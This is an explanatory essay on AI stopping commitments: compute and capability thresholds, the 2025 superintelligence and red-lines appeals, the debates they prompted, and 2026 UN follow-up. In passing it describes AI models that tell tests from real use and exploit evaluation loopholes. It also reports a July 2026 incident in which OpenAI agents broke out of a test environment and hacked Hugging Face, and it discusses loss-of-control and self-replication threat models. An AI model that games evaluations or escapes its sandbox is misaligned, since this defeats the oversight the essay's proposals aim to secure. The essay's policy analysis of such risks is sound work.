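# Commitments to stop AI development: defining the stop by outcome or by technical mechanism

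## What is a stopping commitment, and what does it mean to leave out the mechanism?

A stopping commitment is an advance promise to halt some kind of AI development, or never to begin it, when a stated condition holds. AI companies have made such promises about their own models. Campaigners and researchers want governments to make them too, on behalf of countries or of humanity. Writers on AI policy use several terms for the idea, including "pause", "halt", "ban" and "moratorium". They also use "red line" for a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour they judge unacceptable under any circumstances, and "if-then commitment" for a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we halt until safeguard Y is in place".

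The most far-reaching proposals concern superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal from October 2025, describes this as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading companies say they aim to build it within a decade. Opponents fear that people would lose control of such a system, and some think this could cause human extinction. They also worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn that this loop could yield substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A government that waited for the loop to start would have little time to draft rules, which is one reason to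 make the commitment early.

### The parts of a commitment

Anyone who drafts a stopping commitment has six things to settle:

- whom it binds;
- the trigger, the condition that starts the stop;
- the act it forbids;
- the technical mechanism, the feature of AI development it restricts in order to prevent that act;
- the enforcement machinery, the bodies, inspections and penalties that make it hold;
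- the lifting condition, under which the stop may end or loosen.

Drafters often leave some of these blank. The Future of Life Institute's appeal is one sentence long. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to a longer text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full draft treaty with definitions and numbers.

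| Part | Future of Life Institute | UK and Republic of Korea governments | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Open | Sixteen AI companies | Member states, with the United States and China at the head |
| Trigger | None: the ban applies at once | A severe risk that safeguards cannot bring below the company's own threshold | None: the ban applies at once |
| Act forbidden | Developing superintelligence | Developing or deploying the model in question | Developing or deploying superintelligence, and work that materially advances toward it |
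| Technical mechanism | Open | Each company's choice | Training computation, chip clusters, research methods |
| Enforcement machinery | Open | Public safety frameworks, with no outside body able to compel | A governing council, a technical body, inspectors, sanctions |
| Lifting condition | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Safeguards that bring the risk below the threshold | For negotiation; suggestions include years of proven success in making AI systems safe |

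The treaty draft sets no triggering event for its stop because, as Scher and colleagues explain, nobody can say at what point further progress would produce superintelligence. Under the Seoul text, by contrast, each company sets its risk thresholds in advance, tries safeguards first, and stops only "in the extreme", when no safeguard will keep the risk below them.

Conditions for lifting restrictions have had less attention than the restrictions themselves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) calls any condition for loosening the limits a "relaxation condition" and reserves "termination condition" for one that ends the agreement permanently. The difference matters more for some rules than for others, because states can raise a ceiling on computing power gradually, but a flat ban on superintelligence has no obvious halfway point.

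### Two meanings of "mechanism"

Critics who complain that a call for a stop has no mechanism may mean that it lacks a technical mechanism, because it does not specify which chips, training runs or research methods to restrict. Or they may mean that it lacks enforcement machinery, because it does not specify who would inspect or what would happen to anyone who cheated.

A commitment can lack a technical mechanism, machinery, or both. The Statement on Superintelligence lacks both, so it is a mechanism-free commitment in the full sense. If a company pledged never to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation but let nobody check, its commitment would have a technical mechanism but no machinery. If a group of states banned superintelligence and hired inspectors to decide case by case which experiments to shut down, the ban would have machinery but no technical mechanism, and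 a laboratory could not know beforehand what the inspectors would allow.

The two gaps need different fixes, because a number alone won't restrain a government that intends to cheat, and inspectors still have to know what to look for. A number does help inspectors, though. Scher and colleagues point out that treaties often contain numerical caps because these prevent disputes about what vaguer words mean. A mechanism-specific rule restricts a named technical feature, usually at a stated number.

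A single document can contain both kinds of rule. The first article of the draft treaty obliges each party not to develop superintelligence "by any means", and later articles set computing limits and provide for inspectors. The first article is broad because, according to Scher and colleagues, an agreement that prohibited only machine learning, today's dominant approach, might push researchers toward new methods outside its definitions.

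### Five places to put the trigger

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on estimated risk, on what a model can do, and on the computation used to train it. The series should also include limits on actual harm, which come before estimated risk, and limits on how developers do research, which fall between capability and computation. All except limits on actual harm rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the danger a rule is meant to prevent.

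The computation used to train a model is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on numbers that may have fractional parts. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Their proposed treaty would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most computing capacity the treaty would allow outside monitored facilities, would need about two years at full rated speed to reach that limit.

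A coalition of states might want to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system evades human control and causes large-scale harm on its own. The coalition could write its rule at any of the five levels.

| Level | Example of the rule | What an inspector would look at | When the rule would bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Halt development of any kind of system that has escaped its operators and caused deaths | Incident reports and computer forensics | After the harm |
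| Estimated risk | Do not train or release a system if the chance of losing control of it exceeds one in a million per year | The developer's calculations and the evidence for them | Before training or release, once an estimate exceeds the limit |
| Capability | Halt work on any model that can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there unaided | Test results and the model itself | Partway through training at the earliest, and otherwise between training and release |
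| Development process | Do not let AI systems design and train their successors without human approval of each step | Research logs, training code, interviews with staff | During the research, before the more capable system exists |
| Input | Do not conduct a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Chips, electricity use and training plans | Before training begins |

The harm rule can be applied without a theory of how AI goes wrong, but only if someone reports the harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. The problem is worse for loss of control, because if the first serious case is irreversible, nobody will be in a position to apply the rule. The rule is useful only if smaller accidents come first and people recognise them as warnings.

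Other industries already set limits on estimated risk. American aviation regulators hold that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues, who give both examples, think such limits are the most principled option for AI too, because they refer directly to the likelihood and severity of harm. But they do not want companies to base decisions on them, since AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable and a developer facing a limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. They propose that companies agree on a tolerable risk, work out which abilities would make a model exceed it, and then test mainly for those abilities.

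A process rule applies earlier than a capability test, when there may not yet be anything dangerous to test. Its weakness is that the process is hard to define. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, reports that "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure and that it is unclear whether the term covers borderline cases such as routine compiler optimisation (software rewriting code so that it runs faster). Inspectors would have to watch people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues propose interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and a list of approved training techniques that inspectors could compare code against.

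Computation is an even less direct measure of the danger. Koessler and colleagues call it a "very imperfect proxy" and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer study. The draft treaty relies on it far more, since a run above its limit is illegal whatever the resulting model can do, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception. The two proposals differ largely because their thresholds serve different purposes. Catching a harmless model is a more serious mistake for a prohibition, which stops the model from being built, than for a filter, which only gives the developer some paperwork.

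### Why capability sits in the middle

A capability threshold doesn't specify a technique. A developer who reached the forbidden capability would cross it, whether they used fewer chips, a better algorithm or something quite unlike today's neural networks. Crossing it doesn't necessarily cause harm, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does no damage on a secure server. Koessler and colleagues regard capability as an imperfect proxy for risk because harm also depends on factors such as how many malicious people could use the model, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared.

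Finke is more hopeful and believes that capability restrictions could in principle capture the risks of advanced AI without a proxy, although no one has yet specified capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate gaming. Koessler and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument on misuse. The two positions are closer on loss of control, because the system that has the capability would also be the one to act on it, without an outside attacker. Even then, good containment could keep a capable system from doing harm.

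Superintelligence is itself a capability term, so a call to ban it leaves open which test would reveal it. The draft treaty defines it as AI that could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test directly. Scher and colleagues therefore have the parties presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence. This lets inspectors check compliance with a ban on a capability by counting the FLOP used in training.

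Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so ordinary capability tests could miss dangerous abilities before release. A test at the end of training also finds a dangerous ability only once the model exists. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would then have to control the running of AI systems as well as their training, which would require more invasive measures.

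Companies and campaigners nonetheless favour this level. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes current threshold definitions as largely qualitative, capability-based or both. Legislators have mostly prohibited uses of AI instead. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 90 prohibitions that address a use, 24 that address a capability and 13 that address an outcome. A ban on a use governs what people do with an existing system, so it can leave development unrestricted.

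A rule defined closer to the harm fits its purpose better but is harder to check in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* attributes much of this to when each quantity can be measured. A developer can estimate computation before training, but evaluation results come only after development, and effects on society can be measured only after deployment. Estimated risk is an exception, since a developer can produce a figure at any time, but outsiders have little reason to trust it. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, wants a threshold to be clear, measurable and verifiable and also to correlate with the risk, but these requirements conflict. One participant in the interview study said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk behind it. Finke finds the same tension in the conditions for lifting a stop, where more accurate conditions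 are generally harder to verify. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by the finished system's capabilities, but they chose computation because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training is done.

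## Why do current calls for a stop leave the means open?

The first widely publicised call for a stop was fairly specific. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. But the letter set this limit by comparison with a product, not by a quantity an inspector could measure.

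Even some people who worry about AI now have a low opinion of the letter. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that he thought it deeply flawed and declined to sign, but was at first glad it existed. He now regrets that it did. He says opponents have spent years using it to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if all such people had wanted a pause in 2023 and still wanted one.

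In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers, who included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, did not ask for a law or a pause. The signers of the two main appeals of 2025 do want governments to prohibit something, but they leave others to work out how.

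### What the 2025 texts ask for

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, two non-profits, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. Its signers urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and they want those lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They don't propose any red lines themselves, but they list dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and warn that AI systems that act on their own will become harder and harder to control.

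More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates. The campaign's website later reported more than 300 people and 90 organisations. The signers include people who help build the systems in question, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, who runs information security at Anthropic. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

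The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence call for a ban, the Statement on Superintelligence, followed in October 2025. Mowshowitz, who signed this one, counted 32,214 signatures when he wrote about it. The signatories are politically very mixed and include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

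The institute released a poll of Americans at the same time. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reports that 64% think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% want robust regulation of AI, and 5% support the present state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from the last figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, since someone can dislike the lack of regulation without having a view on superintelligence. The 64% majority is large and is better evidence. But respondents were endorsing a principle, in words close to the Statement's own, and none of the three figures measures whether they would accept limits on computer chips or foreign inspectors in American data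 centres.

The signers read the sentence differently. Bengio talks about what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to expect that the ban could end. The actor Stephen Fry says there is no need to reach for superintelligence, because by definition nobody could understand or control it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, denies that the proposal is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz reads it as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Some of these people would probably not have supported a text that specified how the ban would work or which test would lift it.

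### The organisers' reasons

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does not mention "extinction". In the comments below their announcement, its organisers explain that they hesitated for a long time over the word, then left it out because most of the heads of state and organisations would have refused to sign. They wrote about losing meaningful human control instead. They reasoned that loss of control comes before most of the worst scenarios, including extinction, and early signers had advised them that policymakers would find it more concrete. The call is therefore vague about part of what it aims to prevent, as well as about the means of preventing it.

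The campaign's organisers give a different reason for not endorsing specific lines. They say that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the exact definitions in talks. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA and led the campaign with Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, has defended this by saying that a public demand for lines comes first and the work of finding good ones follows. A more awkward reason was that the core team was unsure how to word the lines, and some drafts looked harmful to people on the team. The organisers also feared that any specific line would make the whole project fail.

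That fear is plausible, given how long the vague version took. Some of the team had expected to finish within ten days of the French AI summit in February 2025, but the Call came out in September. If people who broadly shared a view took that long to agree on a text that specified no red lines, a text with eight or ten might never have appeared.

The organisers divide their examples into prohibited uses of AI and prohibited behaviours of AI systems. The uses include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The behaviours include self-replication without explicit human authorisation and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. Another example would prohibit developing any system that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it. These prohibitions would restrict different people, from generals to software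 engineers, and only some would stop anyone from developing a system.

### The case for agreeing on ends first

The main argument for short statements is that they create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten ministers all privately oppose a rush to superintelligence, and each would speak up if she expected five others to back her. Each could learn from a confidential survey that most of her colleagues agree, but she still wouldn't know whether they had seen the results or expected anyone else to speak, so she might well stay silent. If a newspaper prints a statement signed by all ten, much of that doubt goes away.

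In its introduction to the Statement, the Future of Life Institute says the purpose is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, offers a reason to think this matters. He remembers people at the company saying they needed to sell the public on highly capable AI, or the public would be angry and not let them build it. If developers think this way, visible opposition could worry them even when it comes without a plan.

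According to Mowshowitz, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people can state what they value before they know how to achieve it, and that specific plans can follow once everyone sees how many others care. Tegmark argues that people rightly called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour", and Mowshowitz adds that they hadn't defined "ban" either.

The analogy with child labour holds in part. A nineteenth-century reformer could reasonably call for a ban before settling the minimum age for factory work, but the ban eventually needed an age because employers could not have obeyed it without one. The two cases also differ in how much partial success is worth. A country that got children out of its mines helped those children whatever its neighbours did, but if the fears about superintelligence are right, a country that gives it up gains little when another country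 goes ahead.

Part of what the organisers are doing fits what the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein in the 1990s called "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons for it. Judges with very different theories of free speech, for example, can agree that a particular protester should go free. The Statement's signers also have different reasons. Russell is concerned about human extinction, while the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore also calls building superintelligent machines immoral, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about companies whose products "groom our kids".

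In Sunstein's typical case, however, people agree on a concrete result, and the protester goes home whichever theory is correct. The appeals of 2025 leave the result open as well as the theory. In that respect they are more like a constitutional guarantee of free speech, which drafters can accept even if they would decide the hard cases differently. Such guarantees can work well for centuries, but courts usually decide what they require, and nobody has that authority over a petition.

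These texts may also have attracted so many signatures more because they asked for little in the short term than because they left the means open. A conditional pause, which begins only when tests show a model to be dangerous, does partly specify a method, since somebody has to choose the tests. It should still win more support than an immediate halt, because nobody has to give up work already under way and most people accept that a developer shouldn't build a very dangerous system. Support should grow further as drafters tie the condition more clearly to harm.

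The difference between 2023 and 2025 is consistent with this. Companies would have had to act on the 2023 letter at once. But the Statement's loudest opponents, as Mowshowitz points out, don't believe that anyone will build superintelligence in the next few years, so on their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect development in that time. If people support a stop because it is easy to comply with, campaigners could perhaps be more specific about tests and triggers than they have been without losing that support. This is only a guess, because the texts also differ in their timing and in who promoted them.

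Even someone who wants a conditional pause may doubt that public campaigning is the way to get it. Slogans tend to omit conditions, so the public might end up demanding a blanket ban. A company under pressure may also spend its money on safety work that looks good to outsiders rather than on the most useful work, which is technical and hard to explain.

### Ball's objection

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, called the Statement counterproductive and silly in an online exchange that Mowshowitz recounts. He thinks its loose wording lets signers avoid a choice they would find very unpleasant.

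A ban on superintelligence works only if it binds everyone who could build it, because any country or company that carried on would build it anyway. Someone would therefore have to monitor laboratories and data centres worldwide, including those of the great powers, and be able to shut them down. In Mowshowitz's summary, this means a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". Unlike an ordinary regulator, which answers to a government, it would have to be able to overrule governments on a technology that could decide which of them stays powerful. Ball expects that without such a body, people will build superintelligence soon after it becomes technically possible. He says that any text that set this out honestly "would not feel nice to sign". People who sign the short version feel they have done something good without having to say whether they would accept the institution it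 requires.

Sriram Krishnan, then an AI adviser at the White House, endorsed this and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz objects that Krishnan treats a ban on superintelligence as a ban on all AI, although Krishnan doesn't expect even human-level AI soon.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives some support to Ball's objection, since it calls for monitored facilities, inspectors and bans on some lines of research. It's hard to imagine all 32,214 signers of the Statement agreeing to that. But the draft would put a council of member states in charge, so "unchecked" isn't quite accurate. It's fair to ask whether the members could really restrain the inspectors, or whether anyone could restrain the two strongest members, and the draft's wording can't settle that.

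Alexander doubted that a ban would have to take the form Ball described, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Simeon, another participant, argued that countries routinely ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating any central power. He thought a better design than Ball's could provide the same safety with much less concentration of power. Mowshowitz similarly complained that Ball and Krishnan were offering a choice between building superintelligence at the first opportunity and handing the world to an all-powerful agency, and that forbidding people to say they disliked the first option would not help anyone find a third.

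Simeon is right about domestic law. A national medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market without help from any world body. But this works because a drug that is legal abroad mostly affects people abroad. A superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in one country would threaten all the others, so an international arrangement is still needed, though the comparison leaves open how strong it has to be.

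Ball conceded that the comparison with the abolition of slavery made sense. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence, because his worry was the condition that the ban should last until someone proves the technology safe. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball. Ball replied to Tegmark that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that the two of them disagreed about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. He would rather work on practical, incremental measures. Mowshowitz also favours these, but doubts they will be enough and sees no reason why they should rule out a public statement.

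In much of this exchange, the two sides are addressing different questions. Alexander, Tegmark and Mowshowitz are defending the Statement as a piece of campaigning, and their claims are about what happens when many people declare an aim in public. Ball and Simeon are mostly arguing about law, particularly what a government would have to enact and who would enforce it. The Statement could have been worth publishing even if every available way of carrying it out is frightening, because the horrors of enforcement don't show that people were wrong to say what they fear. But its defenders can't answer a question about enforcement by saying that the Statement creates common knowledge.

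Ball's one claim that bears on campaigning is that it is irresponsible to call for an end when the only means to it are unacceptable. That depends on whether his version of enforcement is the only one, which neither side established in the exchange, and on how great the danger is. Someone who believes that superintelligence built under present conditions would probably kill everyone will put up with an overbearing agency. If the risk is small, the agency may well be the greater threat. The two sides disagree about how bad doing nothing would be, so no answer to Alexander's question about doing nothing would satisfy both.

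### Where are the lines?

A critic who also wants AI regulated raised a different objection to the Global Call. The critic argues that the central question about red lines is where they are, and that a call that omits this amounts to little more than asking governments to govern AI well. A red line should be a threshold that people can see being crossed, and crossing it should trigger drastic action. Most of the organisers' own examples don't meet this standard. Governments already use AI for mass surveillance, and AI systems already pass for human. Models improve gradually on tests of self-replication, with no obvious point at which to stop.

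The critic also made up bad red lines, such as a prohibition on AI systems that take water from communities with a shortage, and found nothing in the Call's definition to exclude them. If the definition covers almost any regulation, people can sign with very different policies in mind and find this out only when somebody drafts the law. This objection directly challenges the argument from common knowledge. Everyone can see from a published list of names that the signers want red lines, but if each signer imagines different lines, nobody can tell from the list what the group would support.

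The organisers replied that the Call was more specific than this. Its signers ask for an international agreement, prohibitions rather than mandatory testing, and enforcement, and they name the risks they want to prevent. The Call sets no thresholds, but regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants had no natural threshold to discover either. They chose an acceptable probability of disaster, and their rules would still have been useful if that number had been ten times higher or lower. A technical body could do the same for AI and revise its thresholds as the science improved.

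The reply deals with the worry about arbitrary thresholds, because speed limits are arbitrary and still useful. It's weaker on the point about consent, because people can agree that there should be some number without agreeing on which one. States will fight over the number because it determines whose work has to stop. The organisers concede that these negotiations could be painful.

Some of the examples on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website have since become more exact. At launch, the cyber example would have prohibited the uncontrolled release of AI agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. It now covers autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure, and also the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws at a rate that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". An evaluator could at least begin to design a test for this, but would have to decide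 how far ahead the attackers must be, and for how long.

The organisers also report that the same six areas of concern kept coming up in six workshops across five countries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. They see this as possible convergence, and it does suggest that people from different countries fear similar things. But the list doesn't specify where the line should go in each area, which was the critic's question.

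### What became of the 2026 deadline?

The Global Call asks for enforceable red lines by a fixed date, so, unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, it can be judged by whether it meets a deadline. Its organisers' plan was more modest. They hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would list clear and verifiable ones. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. Even if everything had gone to plan, 2026 would have ended with only the start of treaty talks.

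Doubts appeared within three months of the launch, when The Future Society gathered 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025 to discuss how to define and enforce red lines. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports broad agreement that governments would probably avoid binding international limits for the time being, and that building red lines gradually into procurement rules, financing and existing law was more realistic. Many participants warned that the lines could become "purely symbolic" without the technical means to check compliance, but participants also widely agreed that durable enforcement could come only after the lines were set. Both views may be right, in which case the early lines will be symbolic for a while, and people may stop working on them before compliance can be checked.

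The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appealed there for worldwide controls (dpa-AFX, *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*), but the UN scheduled the next Dialogue for May 2027, well after the deadline. In Geneva that month, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted that finding agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, called this one of the most honest admissions of the summit where she spoke.

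In September, much more senior officials took up the idea. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Leaders of more than twenty countries, including Germany, Canada and Australia, then jointly called for binding safety rules and human control of advanced AI. They proposed mandatory testing and independent checks, and asked states to consider an international institution to set standards and oversee compliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Refresher, a Slovak news site, *Svetoví lídri varujú pred nekontrolovaným vývojom AI. Žiadajú záväzné bezpečnostné pravidlá*).

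Speakers at the General Assembly that month raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), which also describes the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman and Amodei both addressed that meeting. Amodei asked for common testing standards and for agreements to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

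The concern that campaigners wanted to publicize is now very public, but it is uncertain how much credit they can take for that. The Call got about 300 media mentions, and Bengio presented it to the Security Council in the week of its launch. But in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an event like that would have alarmed governments without any petition.

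The United States rejected the whole approach. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes Trump telling the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue must not drift toward global governance. Ball fears a global authority too, and opposing one is now the stated policy of the country with some of the strongest AI companies. The lack of an agreement is therefore weak evidence about the effect of vague wording, since a government that objects to any global authority over AI would hardly have changed its position because the organisers had named a computing limit.

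The texts that governments accepted in November were mostly about testing and reporting. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, starts with a commitment to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It lists three areas of consensus, none of them a prohibition: predictable regulation, quick results on matters such as incident reporting and verification, and rigorous evaluation. French President Emmanuel Macron later said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

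Efforts to restrict autonomous weapons, one of the Global Call's examples, did even worse in a forum that has discussed them for over a decade. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026, but on 21 November countries meeting in Geneva agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language and pointed out that most countries supported work toward a treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Everyone at the meeting knew how many others objected to such weapons, but that common knowledge was not enough to start negotiations when a few military powers preferred not to be bound.

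Two days later, Guterres closed a special summit on AI safety in Barbados by asking states to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risk. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as saying that the aim was "not to stop innovation or spread fear". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop the framework within a year, which would mean by late 2027. With about five weeks left before the Global Call's deadline, he was still asking for talks to begin, and on something much milder than red lines. The experts in London had identified the US-hosted G20 summit in Miami in mid-December as the last opening for 2026.

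The Call's organisers had already changed their request to specify what governments should restrict. In the *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect, 2026), published on 24 September, they remind governments of the deadline and ask them to open negotiations now. They want governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely, by turning companies' self-imposed limits into a common threshold that independent bodies can verify. They also ask for an authority with power to enforce the rules and for auditors who choose what to test. The Future of Life Institute signed the statement too.

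This is a rule about the development process, and the organisers still leave governments to set the threshold, which will be difficult. The experts in London had discussed an outright ban on systems that update themselves without human involvement, but noted that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit would be politically and technically contentious.

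## What goes wrong when a stop names a technical mechanism?

The organisers of these appeals chose not to name a technical mechanism partly for tactical reasons, but there are also technical arguments for leaving it out. Supporters of this approach claim that nobody knows which line of research leads to the danger, and that if a rule names a mechanism, developers will move to methods it doesn't cover, any number in it will go out of date, and it will stop harmless work. Compute thresholds, which governments have used since 2023, are the best test of these claims. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation at which a duty begins.

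### The numbers in law

The European Union's AI Act, under a rule now in force, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and gives its developer extra obligations. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists no federal successor. California's law on transparency in frontier AI, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP. The law sets no minimum safety standard. The Institute for Law & AI explains that it requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

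None of these laws stops anyone from training a model. A developer who crosses the threshold has to assess risks, report or both. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by contrast, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Experience with the existing laws can therefore show how well the amount of computation identifies the models that matter. It is a weaker guide to how developers would behave if crossing the threshold ended their project, because they would have much more reason to find a way around it.

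### Does anyone know the route?

The European threshold reflects the technology of 2023, when developers mostly improved a language model by training a bigger one on more text. In the autumn of 2024 they began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests of 179 models into a single scale of capability. On that scale, a forecast made in September 2024 by extending the earlier trend would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, and every model that advanced the frontier in that year was a reasoning model. So about a year after lawmakers chose the threshold, much of the progress was coming from a technique that added little to the amount of computation used in training, which is what the threshold measures.

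This partly supports the claim that nobody knows the route. But the forecast was only slightly wrong, and developers built reasoning models on top of large models trained in the older way. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, but that more computation in initial training still helps. A lawmaker who relied on computation in 2023 was therefore not badly wrong about what a leading model requires.

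The claim is stronger for methods that don't exist yet. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers whether they could see a clear path to AI systems that do AI research. Most of those at the leading companies could, and expected to get there through small improvements. Academics more often thought it would first take a conceptual breakthrough. The 25 came from 182 people who were invited but not chosen at random, so the counts are weak evidence, but the disagreement matters for drafting a rule. If the company researchers are right, a drafter can describe the dangerous route, because it is roughly the present one with more resources, but if the academics are right, the drafter would have to restrict a method that nobody has invented.

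### Moving to a route the rule leaves open

OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example of substitution without legal pressure. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably took less training computation than its predecessor, although it was better at many useful tasks such as coding. Epoch attributes this to a change in how developers divided computation between pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and the post-training that follows. Until 2024, they typically used a hundred times more computation for pre-training than for post-training. New reasoning techniques let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million and $2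 million.

This finding covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more computation in total on GPT-5 once experiments are included. Epoch also regarded the drop as temporary and expected GPT-6 to need more computation than GPT-4.5. But GPT-5 wasn't a complete exception. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models took less than three times GPT-4's training computation, while the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was one of the larger ones but didn't clearly beat its rivals. An inspector who ranked models from that period by computation would have put some of them in the wrong order.

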